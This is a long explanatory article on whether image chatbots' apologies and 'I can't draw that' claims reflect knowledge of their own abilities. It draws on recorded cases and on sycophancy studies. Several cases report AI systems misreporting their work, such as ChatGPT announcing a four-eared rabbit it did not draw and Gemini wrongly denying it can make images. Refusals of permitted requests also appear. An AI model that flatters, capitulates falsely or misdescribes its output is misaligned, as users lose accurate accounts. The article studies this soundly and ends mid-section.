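# Whether an image model's admission that it cannot draw something reflects knowledge of its own abilities

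## How an image system draws and how it talks about its drawing

An image system is a chat product that makes pictures from descriptions the user types. It returns each picture with some text, which may be a caption, a question or, when the user complains, an apology. A text model reads the conversation and writes the replies, and an image generator turns an instruction into a picture. Some products use two separate networks for these jobs and others use a single one. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the combined output of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's developer interface at 4 billion images a week.

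Suppose a user asks such a system for a flat map of an island, seen straight from above, with no tilt, globe curvature or raised relief. The system returns a picture of the island at an angle, with mountains standing up from the surface. The user objects. The text model writes an apology that acknowledges the tilt and promises a proper top-down view. The second picture is tilted too. After another round, the text model writes that the system cannot make flat maps at all. This example is invented, but it follows the pattern of recorded dialogues about other pictures.

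The text model may admit failure only because it has learned that people apologise when someone complains. It may instead detect the tilt correctly but have no way to correct it in the drawing. Or it may have some partial knowledge of what the system can and cannot draw. Choosing between these explanations means asking whether the model's judgement controls what it draws, and whether its statements predict its successes and failures. The answers depend on which part of the system wrote the apology, which part drew the map, and what passed between them.

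### Two networks with an instruction between them

ChatGPT with DALL·E 3, an image generator from 2023, is the clearest example of the divided design. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the language model GPT-4 talked with the user and wrote the prompts that went directly to DALL·E 3. OpenAI had tuned the combination so that GPT-4 expanded a vague request into a detailed one. DALL·E 3, a diffusion model, then produced a new image by starting from random noise and refining it step by step into a picture that fitted the text.

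Corrections followed the same route. OpenAI told users that if a picture was not quite right, they could ask ChatGPT for tweaks in a few words. But these tweaks worked through new, more detailed prompts "instead of through editing the image directly". In the flat-map case, GPT-4 would receive the complaint and write a new description, perhaps one specifying a strict top-down view, and DALL·E 3 would draw another map from it.

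The tilt could enter at either stage. GPT-4 could write a poor instruction. OpenAI warned in the system card that automatic rewriting may alter the meaning of a prompt, and reported that early versions sometimes added people to scenes. If GPT-4 added towering peaks to the island, the instruction would encourage DALL·E 3 to draw raised relief. GPT-4 could also write a good instruction and DALL·E 3 could still draw its usual sort of map. The user sees only the picture, so they cannot easily tell which happened. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, made this point about elephants that appeared in pictures after the user had asked for none. The fault was hard to locate because the rewriting and the drawing were separate steps. A request for "no tilt" may well have the same problem.

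The divided design is still in use. According to xAI's developer documentation page *Image generation*, the company's chat model decides when to call the image tool, writes the image prompt, picks the aspect ratio and returns the finished picture with its text response. It can also chain calls to generate a picture and then edit it within one request.

### One network for words and pictures

A unified model is one network trained to interpret and generate both text and images. Language models produce text as a series of tokens, small units such as words or pieces of words, and pick each one based on those before it, a process called autoregressive generation. If the network can also represent pictures as tokens, it can continue a conversation with a sentence or an image.

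Unified models connect writing and drawing in different ways. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three families. Janus-Pro is purely autoregressive. Qwen-Image and BLIP3-o attach a diffusion model to an autoregressive one, whose internal state, or information extracted from it, steers the drawing. BAGEL deeply integrates both jobs in one transformer, the type of network behind most language models. So some "unified" models still have a language part that sends output to a separate drawing part, but that output is a pattern of numbers, whereas GPT-4 sent a paragraph of text.

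A model that uses one network for both text and images may still fail to draw what it can work out in words. Niu and colleagues gave such models small puzzles, such as drawing as many erasers as 3 − 2, or drawing the animal that a letter stood for under a made-up code. The four open models' average scores ranged from about 2% to 5%. When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning first, its average rose from about 3% to 51%. The tasks were artificial and the models were openly available ones from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how often commercial products fail. They do suggest that a single network's knowledge need not be equally available for talking and for drawing.

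OpenAI moved ChatGPT towards this design in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the diffusion-based DALL·E with the new generator, an "autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". The launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025), adds that the model could build on both the images and the text in a conversation. A second attempt at the flat map could then take the first, tilted map as input along with the complaint. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for unified models, defines multi-turn editing as this kind of chain, in which a first text yields a first picture, that picture and a second text yield a second picture, and so on.

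### What is public about ChatGPT and Gemini

Even for the 2025 version, it is unclear how the work is divided between the chat model and the image generator. OpenAI called the generator native, but the same addendum describes a "primary chat model" that can refuse to trigger image generation, and filters that act after a call to an image generation tool. A whiteboard in one of the launch post's sample pictures shows a chain from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels, though this only hints at the actual design. Interconnects gave a similar arrangement as the best outside guess.

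The newest version found in OpenAI's announcements is Images 2.6, of 4 November 2026, but the developer documentation for its predecessor, Images 2.5, gives the most detail on how the parts work together. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a developer chooses a chat model (GPT-6 Astra in the example) and separately an image model such as GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. The chat model decides when to draw and revises the prompt, and the developer can read the revision. In OpenAI's sample, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the revised prompt adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. GPT-4 embellished prompts for DALL·E 3 in a similar way.

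Earlier pictures can now stay in the conversation, and the system can either edit one or generate a new image. This choice could matter a good deal for the flat map. OpenAI advertises that its recent models keep more of the details when they edit, so an edit of a tilted map might also keep its viewpoint. Generating a new image would at least avoid carrying that viewpoint over.

Lee and colleagues class GPT-5 as a unified model, but in OpenAI's developer interface a chat model writes prompts for a separately named image model. Both descriptions may be fair, since "unified" can refer to what a product accepts and returns or to the network inside it. The ChatGPT app may also work differently from the developer interface.

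Little else is known about how the system works. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) mentions a thinking mode that adds reasoning and tool use to image generation. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the policy checks before and after drawing and, in general terms, the training data. Neither card states the architecture, whether the image model shares parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with the text model, or whether the text model examines a finished picture before commenting on it. OpenAI's longer developer guide, also titled *Image generation*, gives one technical detail, that models before GPT-Image-2 first produced image tokens. For later models, OpenAI lists prices per image token but does not explain the method.

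There is less evidence about Gemini, Google's assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* reports that Google had recently released a similar function that emphasized conversational editing. Lee and colleagues also place Gemini among the unified models. Neither source shows what passes between the writing and the drawing in Gemini's current image system, or whether one network does both.

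### What the text model has when it apologises

In every design, the text model receives the conversation as input, including the user's complaint. The user has just written that the map is tilted, so the model can agree that it is tilted without any other source. The text model may also have the instruction it wrote for the generator, which lets it compare that instruction with the user's request.

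Whether the text model has access to the picture depends on the system. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 describes prompts being sent to the generator but does not mention pictures being returned to GPT-4, so an apology there could be based on text alone. In the current developer interface, the context can include the picture, and the text model could in principle check a complaint against it. A unified model can likewise take its own earlier picture as input for its next reply. However, a network can have a picture among its inputs and still produce a reply that hardly depends on it.

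None of these published descriptions mentions a record of how often the system succeeded in drawing a flat map when asked for one. That knowledge would have to come from training, from earlier failures in the same conversation, or from notes that the developer supplies. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* describes an example of such notes, the system prompt, or standing instructions, that OpenAI gave ChatGPT for use with DALL·E 3. The prompt listed the three available image sizes. If ChatGPT then told a user which sizes it could make, the answer would be correct and would come from the prompt.

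When the text model and the image generator are separate networks, the text model's statement about what "I" can draw is about the other network. Their relationship is roughly that of an editor and an illustrator. An editor can know an illustrator's weaknesses very well, but only from seeing the work or hearing about it.

### Three kinds of statement

The flat-map exchange contains statements that different facts would make true.

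An **error admission** is a statement that a particular finished picture is wrong. For example, anyone can check whether "This map is tilted" is true by looking at the map. Its truth does not depend on why the text model produced it or on what the system will draw next.

An **inability claim** is a statement that the system cannot do a kind of task at all. Three tilted maps are too few to establish that it cannot draw a flat one, and if "cannot" means "never", one proper flat map refutes the claim. If it means "almost never", testing the claim takes a fair number of attempts with varied wording. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) also reports that developers can now set how much the model plans a scene before it draws, so a claim that holds with little planning could fail with more.

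A single picture shows little about an image model's ability to draw something, because that ability is a rate of success. In its 2025 launch post, OpenAI labelled many samples with the number of tries behind them. A cat with a detective hat and a monocle was "Best of 1", the whiteboard was "Best of 8", and a diagram of a vehicle with triangular wheels was "Best of ~16". A user who tries only once may get a picture that OpenAI would have discarded.

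A **success forecast** is a probability of success stated before an attempt, such as a 20% chance that the next map will be flat. Testing such a forecast takes many forecasts and outcomes, because a single map can't show that 20% was right or wrong. The promise in the apology that the next map will be flat is a cruder forecast, which puts the chance near 100%.

One of these statements can be true while another is false. The text model can correctly describe the second map as tilted but wrongly predict that the third will be flat. It can also describe every tilted map correctly but wrongly claim that the system cannot draw a flat one, if one prompt in ten would have produced one.

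### Pictures that cannot exist and pictures a system rarely makes

Some requested pictures cannot exist. For example, a flat map of the whole Earth cannot show every distance at the same scale, because a sphere cannot be flattened without stretching. A model can work this out from geometry without knowing anything about its own abilities. A suitable response would be visual abstention, which means saying that the picture is impossible and not producing one.

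The flat map of an island, by contrast, can be drawn, and any atlas contains examples. If a system keeps failing to draw one, the obstacle lies in the system, and a true claim of inability would have to reflect some fact about the system.

OpenAI warns in its developer guide that its image models may have difficulty placing elements precisely in layout-sensitive compositions. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* includes tasks that need a precise physical model of the world, such as origami guides, among the stated weaknesses of that version. Sukhareva (2026), in *ChatGPT Creates Monsters*, claimed that the architecture behind Image-1.5 would never reliably produce precise maps. She had asked that model for 100 animals with their names underneath and received misshapen creatures, with more errors towards the end of the image. Her claim may be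 too strong, and OpenAI has since released versions 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6. A map can also be flat without being precise, since it can show the island from straight above with every town in the wrong place. None of this establishes that today's ChatGPT fails at flat maps. The flat map stands for any possible picture that a given system seldom gets right.

An image system may also say "I can't make that" because of a rule, and such a refusal is not evidence of how well it can draw. OpenAI's chat model can decline to start a drawing on policy grounds, and it sometimes declines requests that the policy allows. In the company's 2025 tests, adding chat-model refusals to the other filters cut the share of permitted requests that went through from 94% to 86% on prompts from human testers probing the safeguards. The share stayed above 99% on prompts that resembled ordinary use.

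### Terms for judging the statements

**Calibration** is how closely the probabilities a system states match how often the outcomes occur. If a system gives each of fifty map requests a 20% chance of success and about ten maps come out right, its forecasts are calibrated.

**Discrimination** is giving higher forecasts to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. A system that forecasts a 20% chance of success for every request can be calibrated overall, if 20% of them succeed, but it has no discrimination, so its forecasts don't help in deciding which requests to attempt.

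**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common score for discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

**Privileged self-knowledge** is knowledge a model has of itself that neither general facts about AI systems nor an outside observer would supply. A text model that reports trouble with precise layouts has not shown such knowledge, because OpenAI's guide contains the same warning. It would give better evidence if it predicted which particular maps would fail, and did so more accurately than an observer with the same public information and past pictures.

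**Sycophancy** is agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. A user can test for it by complaining that a map is tilted when the system has correctly drawn it flat. A sycophantic system apologises anyway. When the map really is tilted, a sycophantic apology reads the same as an accurate one.

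## Recorded cases of admitting an error and repeating it

The flat-map exchange is invented, but several people have published real ones like it. Most of them chose requests they expected to be hard, so their accounts are better evidence that such exchanges happen than of how often they happen.

### Admissions followed by the same error

In *Image generation: Still crazy after all these years* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey. It kept drawing a tree that grew out of the monkey. According to Marcus, ChatGPT recognised its error and still could not get the picture right. He published the dialogue as a screenshot, and "recognises" is his word for what ChatGPT's text showed. ChatGPT may only have been agreeing with a complaint from him.

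Marcus wrote that users can get the pictures they want if they fiddle with prompts. He complained that they can't count on the system to interpret a given prompt correctly.

Will Keleher, a blogger, asks every new image generator for an art deco silhouette of a spider with its left front leg missing. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, he writes that Gemini had recently "at least realized it failed", although its spider still had eight legs. OpenAI claimed significantly better instruction following for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in the system card it published on 21 April 2026. That model came closer but removed the wrong leg. When Keleher asked it to remove the correct one, he got a five-legged spider with a scrap of the unwanted leg floating in space.

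Keleher later added an update saying that someone who understood image models better than he did had produced the right spider after a few attempts. So the last paragraph of his post refutes its title, which, read literally, is a claim of inability. Keleher doesn't say which model the other person used, and his plain request may still fail most of the time. But if Gemini, after noticing its failure, had also declared such spiders impossible, it would have been wrong.

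Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recorded the most detailed admission in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). He asked ChatGPT-4o for a coffee cup with many holes and objected that the coffee would stream out of the one it drew. The next picture had the same fault, and he objected again. ChatGPT agreed and explained that the picture showed a full cup whose walls would leak immediately. It offered a version with decorative holes in the outer wall and a solid liner inside. Davis accepted, but the new picture had no visible liner and looked much like the first one.

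Davis had already made the complaint twice, so ChatGPT's agreement alone is weak evidence that it had detected anything. The liner is more interesting because Davis had not mentioned one and it would have solved the problem. The text model had worked out a sensible repair, but it did not appear in the picture. It is unclear from the transcript whether the instruction failed to convey the repair or the image model failed to draw it.

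### Announcing a correction that did not happen

For an earlier report with the same title, Davis (2024) tried most of these requests, seventeen in all, on ChatGPT-4o in November 2024, when ChatGPT still sent written prompts to DALL·E 3. He gave ChatGPT three chances at each picture and described the fault after every wrong one.

The first request was for a rabbit with four ears. ChatGPT announced a cute rabbit with four ears, but the picture showed two. When Davis pointed this out, ChatGPT announced an updated rabbit with four long ears, but it again had two. After another complaint, ChatGPT announced a rabbit that "now clearly has four distinct ears", but that picture was also wrong. Davis noticed that the ears had grown larger each time.

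ChatGPT does not explicitly admit an error in any of these replies. Words such as "updated" imply that the previous picture needed changing, but the rest of each reply describes the new one falsely. ChatGPT could have found the mistake by looking at the picture, but it may have been describing only the instruction it had just written.

ChatGPT also repeated its error when asked for a violin without a bridge, drawing three nearly identical violins, each with a bridge. In its second and third replies, it described the strings as lying flat against the body. Davis remarked that strings would lie there without a bridge, but the pictures did not show this. When he asked for a person with the "parts that hold things" in purple, ChatGPT correctly named the hands in its second reply but used purple throughout the sketch.

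Some corrections worked. Davis asked for a cat with human hands and got a picture with a human behind the cat. He asked for the cat alone, and the second picture was right. The polite announcement that came with it was worded much like those that came with the failed rabbit pictures, so a user who had only the text could not have told the success from the failures.

### Claims of ability and claims of inability

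Surge AI sells data services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still have weaknesses to fix, but its account from about late 2025 gives one user's attempts in order. An accountant called Kimberly, who wanted to change her business logo, asked ChatGPT to emphasise the letters "ABILITY" inside the word "STABILITY", and it highlighted "TA". On the second attempt it emphasised the right letters but deleted the others, and on the third it highlighted "TA" again.

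She then asked ChatGPT whether it could make the change, so that she could move on if it could not. ChatGPT said yes and described exactly what she wanted, but the next logo was the worst so far. She gave up after five attempts and took the request to Gemini, which first returned the original logo unchanged. Gemini could describe the logo in detail, and at one point it offered reasons why its image tool was not working. It kept trying, and she gave up there too.

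Kimberly's question comes closer to testing self-knowledge than the rabbit case did, because she asked about the ability itself. She also asked after three failures in the same conversation, so the text model had more evidence against the ability than at the start.

A model can also wrongly deny that it can produce images. In December 2025, a user called BearBaby complained on Google's developer forum about selecting Gemini's image mode and requesting a flyer for a food festival (BearBaby, 2025, *Using Gemini Nano Banana AI to generate an image*). Gemini replied that it was a text model and could not output an image file, and offered a written layout instead. The same thing happened several times over two days.

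BearBaby also wrote that the system had forced the session back into text-only mode. If so, the text model may have had no image tool to call, and its statement would have been true of that session but false of Gemini as a product. BearBaby asked Gemini about the problem and took its answer as an acknowledgement of a serious structural failure. The answer is poor evidence of such a failure, because nothing in the exchange suggests that Gemini had any information about the fault beyond the conversation.

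In *ChatGPT Blows Mapmaking 101*, a post apparently from 2025, Marcus reports that ChatGPT offered him a bar graph in place of a map and claimed not to know how to make maps. A minute later, on a different question, it made one. He asked for the American states with major ports and above-average income, and over the conversation he got five maps, all different and none quite right. Florida appeared on the first map but not the second. When Marcus asked why, ChatGPT cited stricter income criteria, complimented him on noticing and offered to redraw the map.

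The table sorts these cases by what the system claimed and what it then did in the same session.

| | Drew what the user wanted | Did not draw it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed or implied that it could | Davis's deer with two heads, correct at the first attempt | Davis's rabbit with four ears; the logo described by Surge AI |
| Claimed that it could not | The maps that Marcus received, though with wrong states on them | The festival flyer that BearBaby requested |

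A system that says it cannot draw something and then doesn't try always falls in the bottom right cell, whether or not it was right. A system that knew its limits would often end up there too. The flyer case is in that cell, even though Gemini makes images for other users. To test a claim of inability, someone has to make the system try anyway.

Davis records one borderline case. After two wrong sketches of a person with purple hands, ChatGPT reported that its tool could not process the picture, and offered to try again or adjust the request. Davis gave it credit for stopping before a third wrong drawing, and added that one of its major failings was not recognising when it was in trouble. The credit may be too generous, because the message reads like the report of a technical fault and ChatGPT did not say that the task was beyond it.

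### How well current systems draw maps

The broadest recent evidence on maps is *Information Distortion and Cartographic Quality in AI-Generated Thematic Maps* (Sobczak and Gołębiowska, 2026), a University of Warsaw study of 704 maps, 88 from each of eight popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Midjourney. The maps showed temperature, population density, political divisions or biomes, for areas ranging from the whole world to districts within countries. The prompts followed a standard form, and experts weighted the assessment criteria by importance.

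The maps scored best on titles, style, layout and coverage of the right area. They scored worst on the data shown, place names and borders, which are what most people consult a map for. The choice of tool affected quality most, followed by the size of the area. The claim that "AI cannot draw maps" is therefore too broad to be very useful, even without considering the kind of map.

A map of Africa on a slide that the US State Department showed at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro on 26 July 2026 had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It was meant to mark six countries that receive American health funding. IBTimes UK's *Trump Staff Cuts Blamed After Watermarked OpenAI Map Mislabels Africa* (2026) reports that the map named and placed all six incorrectly, and that Reuters found a watermark that identifies images made with OpenAI tools. The map showed Nigeria landlocked in the Sahara.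 According to Africanews' *AI-generated Africa map blunder overshadows U.S. presentation at global AIDS conference* (2026), the department said a team member had added the map in a last-minute change.

The linguistics blog Language Log also discussed the slide in *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026). One commenter judged the outline of the continent pretty accurate and suggested that the coloured shapes followed river basins. No commenter complained of tilt or raised relief, so the slide seems to have shown a flat map with its countries in the wrong places.

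Cartographers disagree about how much AI-generated maps have improved. The International Cartographic Association's Commission on Map Design has been publishing a map a day in 2026, many of them made with ChatGPT. Entries on its *International Ranger Day (212/365)* page describe several months of really bad mistakes at the start of the year. By late July, one mapmaker had checked his map of tiger habitats against published maps and thought ChatGPT had done a pretty good job, with much better labelling than earlier in the year.

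The Map Room's *Gatekeepers, Luddites, Haters and AI-Generated Maps* (2026) takes the other side. It cites Daniel Huffman's criticism of serious inaccuracies in some of the commission's maps, including a United States with two Ohios, and adds an insurance company's map of Belgium with two Namurs. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the commission's writers were defending their experiment against hostile comments and the Map Room's writer opposes generative AI altogether. Their observations are still compatible, because a system that draws one good tiger map can easily put a second Ohio on the next map.

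Results also depend on whether the system works from geographic data. In *Gen AI Draws Terrible Maps of Southeast Asia*, a post from August 2025, Tom Pepinsky, who teaches Southeast Asian politics, describes asking ChatGPT for a map of the region's language families. He gave the written explanation beside the first map an A-minus, but the map used national borders as language borders, and its legend did not match its colours. His corrections made it worse, and when he told ChatGPT not to follow national boundaries, it still did. He then had another OpenAI model, o3, build the map from downloaded data files. After about two hours of supervision and correction, he had a map that he called pretty good, with several errors left.

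*Generative AI in Map-Making* (Affolter and colleagues, 2025) offers a technical reason for the difference. Image diffusion models struggle to draw accurate maps because a text prompt gives little control over where things go. The paper's own system guides the drawing with vector data, which stores the positions of features such as roads and coasts as coordinates. Pepinsky's ChatGPT would have been roughly right to say that it could not draw his map from a description, but wrong to say that it could not make one at all.

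None of this shows how well current systems draw a view from straight above, and the evidence on that is older and thinner. In a thread on the role-playing forum EN World, *D&D 5E (2024) Using AI for Your Home Game*, one player complained that AI tools rarely gave him a real top-down battle map. He said the maps were almost always in perspective or isometric, which means drawn from an angle without distant things shrinking. Another player replied with thirteen maps he had just made, two of which had file names dated 27 November 2024. He said that most were not truly top-down, but a couple were and some others came very close. The tool therefore usually failed at a simple request, but it would have been false to say that it could not draw a top-down map.

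In *Getting a Top Down view image*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user similarly kept failing to get an image of a metro train without tracks, seen only from above. A second user tried and failed too. He suggested several possible reasons, including that image models often ignore words such as "no" and that they stick to familiar views, much as they draw clocks at ten past ten. He wrote that he would not be surprised if no OpenAI model could currently produce the image.

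Some of the errors may come from ambiguous requests. In *Does anyone know a reliable way for controlling perspective of isometric images*, a later thread about GPT-4o, a commenter advises against using "from above" alone because it is ambiguous, and recommends stating the direction and angle of the view. A picture at 45 degrees is also a view from above, so some tilted maps may be reasonable responses to vague instructions.

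### How quickly an inability claim goes out of date

The train thread ends with a reply recommending ChatGPT's new image generation, which could show a train from multiple perspectives without difficulty. Someone who had tried to do this had reasonably guessed that no OpenAI model could, but the new release made that guess wrong before the thread ended.

Davis's two reports show the same thing on a larger set of pictures. In November 2024, ChatGPT failed on 11 of his 17 requests, with three attempts at each. On 8 July 2025 he ran all 17 again, and it failed on only 4 of those 11. It drew the rabbit with four ears and the violin without a bridge correctly at the first attempt. Most of the wrong pictures were much closer to the request than before. ChatGPT also failed on a new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible.

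Suppose ChatGPT had told Davis in November 2024 that it could not draw a rabbit with four ears. Three failures would have given that statement some support, but it would have been false eight months later. The product was called ChatGPT-4o on both dates, but OpenAI had replaced its image generator in between. A text model that had learned about its drawing from the older pictures would have been describing the old generator.

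A standing refusal would have the same problem. In September 2025, GPT-5 drew possums and hands well but pointed the labels at the wrong parts, and Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) asked why OpenAI did not have it politely refuse to make labelled images. By July 2026, the tiger map's author was reporting much better labels. The Africa slide appeared in the same week, so a refusal would have spared the State Department some embarrassment but also prevented the tiger map from being made.

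### Selection and repetition

These cases reached the public because somebody found them funny, annoying or useful in an argument. A user who gets a flat map on the second try has no reason to write about it. Marcus looks for unusual combinations of objects because he expects image models to fail on them, and Surge publishes its logo story in a series about failures. Davis is the main exception because he worked through a fixed list and reported the successes too. But his list dates from 2022 and he had already published it, so some of the improvement could come from developers having seen it.

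The recorded cases are also very few. Davis's seventeen requests, with one conversation for each, are the largest set here that includes both the replies and the pictures. The Warsaw study has hundreds of maps, but it scored only the maps, so it doesn't show what the systems claimed.

Most of the attempts in these stories were made within a single conversation, where the earlier pictures or prompts and the user's complaints may influence the next drawing, so three failures in a row may not be independent. Hardly anyone repeated the identical request in new conversations and counted the results. Kimberly's "TA" might have come back every time, or it might have been specific to that one chat.

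## The view that the admission is learned conversation

When a customer complains about a piece of work, the person who made it usually apologises and offers to fix it, and language models train on a great many exchanges like this. The flat-map apology may simply be what the text model learned to write after a complaint, in this case about a tilt. The apology would then depend on the conversation and might have nothing to do with the map.

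In the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger told ChatGPT that it had advised a startup a month earlier to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised anyway. The blogger was objecting to people, including some journalists, who treat a chatbot's apology as real reflection and expect it to behave differently afterwards. A user who expects a better map after the apology for the tilted one is treating the apology in the same way.

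### How training could teach a model to apologise

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Simon Willison's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* quotes OpenAI on the next step, which is to fine-tune the model on "a broad set of ideal responses written by humans". Developers then train it further on signals of which replies people prefer. If the people who write and rate replies prefer a gracious apology to an argument, both steps teach the model to apologise. Most users who complain about a picture probably have a good reason, so apologising is usually right and is an easy habit to learn.

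Users' ratings can have a large effect on how a model responds. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

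The best evidence on when in training models learn this habit comes from Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested thirteen versions of open models in five families, ranging from base models to finished products. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then received the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no other answer.

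The three base models testable this way generally gave up a fifth or fewer of their correct answers, and almost none of those they held most firmly. Every version with further training gave up more than its base model. The finished models gave up over half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

The habit was already present after fine-tuning on example responses, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one model family, Tülu-3, and increased it in another, OLMo-2. So preference training can strengthen the habit, but a model can learn it from example responses alone.

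Models changed their answers even more often when the user named another answer. For example, when the user replied "I think the answer is B", the further-trained models switched to that answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly. "The map is tilted" is closer to this kind of objection than to "Are you sure?", because it supplies an alternative answer. The main experiments used text and fairly small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to ChatGPT.

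*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads (components that move information between words) that suppress a model's original correct answer and promote a revised one when the model is asked only "Are you sure?" So a model can retreat from a correct answer it had already worked out.

### Accusing the system of an error it did not make

The false complaint used to test for sycophancy can also test this explanation if the tester repeats it over many maps. Several people who have not seen the conversations first sort the system's maps into flat and tilted. The tester then tells the system that each map is tilted and records whether it agrees. If the system agrees equally often for flat and tilted maps, its agreement does not indicate whether a map is tilted.

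Suppose that it admits an error 95% of the time when the map is tilted and 70% of the time when the map is flat. These rates are invented. Suppose also that, before the system replies, the map is as likely to be tilted as flat. After an admission, the chance that it is tilted is

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.825 ≈ 0.58.

The admission raises the chance only from 50% to about 58%, even though the system almost always admits its real errors. The increase depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is about 1.36 here. If the user had looked at the map and was already 90% sure it was tilted, the admission would raise that to about 92%.

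A user would learn much more from a very apologetic system's rare denials than from its admissions. This system denies a tilt in 5% of its tilted maps and 30% of its flat ones, so if a tilt was as likely as not beforehand, a denial lowers the chance to about 14%.

The test needs two controls. The first is to replay each conversation with the objection deleted, as Huang and Zhang (2026) did in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, because a model may change its answer when asked again even if nobody has objected. The second is to ask "Is this map flat?" half the time and "Is this map tilted?" the other half, because Huang and Zhang also found that pressure pushed several models towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions.

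The wording of the complaint matters too. In their experiments on moral judgements, a user's fairly confident opposing opinion shifted GPT-5-mini's answers by 38 percentage points more than the control did, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion shifted them by only 5. Other models reacted more to the challenge. A system that has drawn a flat map could therefore maintain that it is flat when asked "Are you sure?" but agree that it is tilted when told "I think it's tilted".

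### Giving up correct readings of images

No published study appears to have run this test on pictures the system drew itself. In the closest experiments, researchers show a model somebody else's picture, ask a question about it and then dispute the answer.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) did this with five current models that write out their reasoning before answering. They drew 462 questions from four sets, covering clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs chosen to test for stereotypes. They kept only the questions a model had answered correctly, then had a user push a wrong answer in five ways, including a plain statement and a claim of authority. A panel of language models judged whether the model had adopted the wrong answer.

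When the objection came as a second message, models gave up between 11% (Grok-4.2-Reasoning) and 54% (Mistral-Small-4) of their correct answers, averaged over the five kinds of pressure. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview gave up 24%, GPT-5.4-Mini 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 51%. A plain statement, which is what a user makes by just saying "the map is tilted", was the most effective kind of pressure overall, ahead of claims of authority.

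The pressure also affected the models' reasoning about the images. On the mathematical figures, Islam and colleagues gave models back their own reasoning from before the objection, and 79% of the answers that had changed to the user's wrong one became correct again. So the models had often reasoned their way to the user's answer. Likewise, a model that apologizes and describes the tilt in convincing detail may have found it in the picture because the user said it was there.

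Models that process video have the same weakness. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's accuracy on one set of questions fell by 46% after the user said its correct answers were wrong.

These studies show how often models back down when they are right. To judge how strongly backing down indicates an error, one also needs to know how often models back down when they are wrong. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for yes-or-no questions about images. Its correction rate is the share of wrong answers that a model fixes when the user is right, and its sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that a model changes when the user is wrong.

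Qwen2-VL-7B had a correction rate of 34% and a sycophancy rate of 13%. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the rates were 42% and 19%. Both models backed down more than twice as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so on these questions their agreement with criticism was some evidence that they had made a mistake. It would have been no evidence if the models had merely produced a standard reply to criticism.

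Pi and colleagues also tried to make Qwen2-VL-7B less sycophantic. The last column of the table shows the calculation above applied to their rates, starting from even odds.

| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Fixed a wrong answer | Spoiled a correct answer | Chance that the first answer was wrong, after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.39% | 13.00% | 73% |
| Prompted to reason in stages | 60.04% | 35.10% | 63% |
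| Fine-tuned to resist misleading users | 6.18% | 0.55% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned to describe the image and reflect first | 28.86% | 3.47% | 89% |

The version that learned to resist misleading users makes the most trustworthy admissions, but it hardly ever makes one, even when it is wrong. An image system that behaved this way would insist that nearly all its tilted maps were correct. The version that describes the image first is more useful because its admissions are almost as trustworthy and it makes over four times as many when it is wrong.

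Sycophancy was worse with images than with text. When Pi and colleagues replaced some images with written descriptions that contained the answer, the share of answers GPT-4o changed fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. They think models are less confident about images because they have trained on far less image data. Lowering the image resolution slightly increased the rate for most of the models they tried, which fits this explanation. The models are now old, and the questions were simpler than judging the viewpoint of a map.

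### Agreement with and without checking

Two models can write the same apology for different reasons. Huang and Zhang saw this when they gave six recent models arithmetic problems. In each problem, a program updates two counters over many rounds, and the model must say whether one of them ends above a threshold. The problems have a definite answer, so a model that changes its answer is either correcting a mistake or making a new one.

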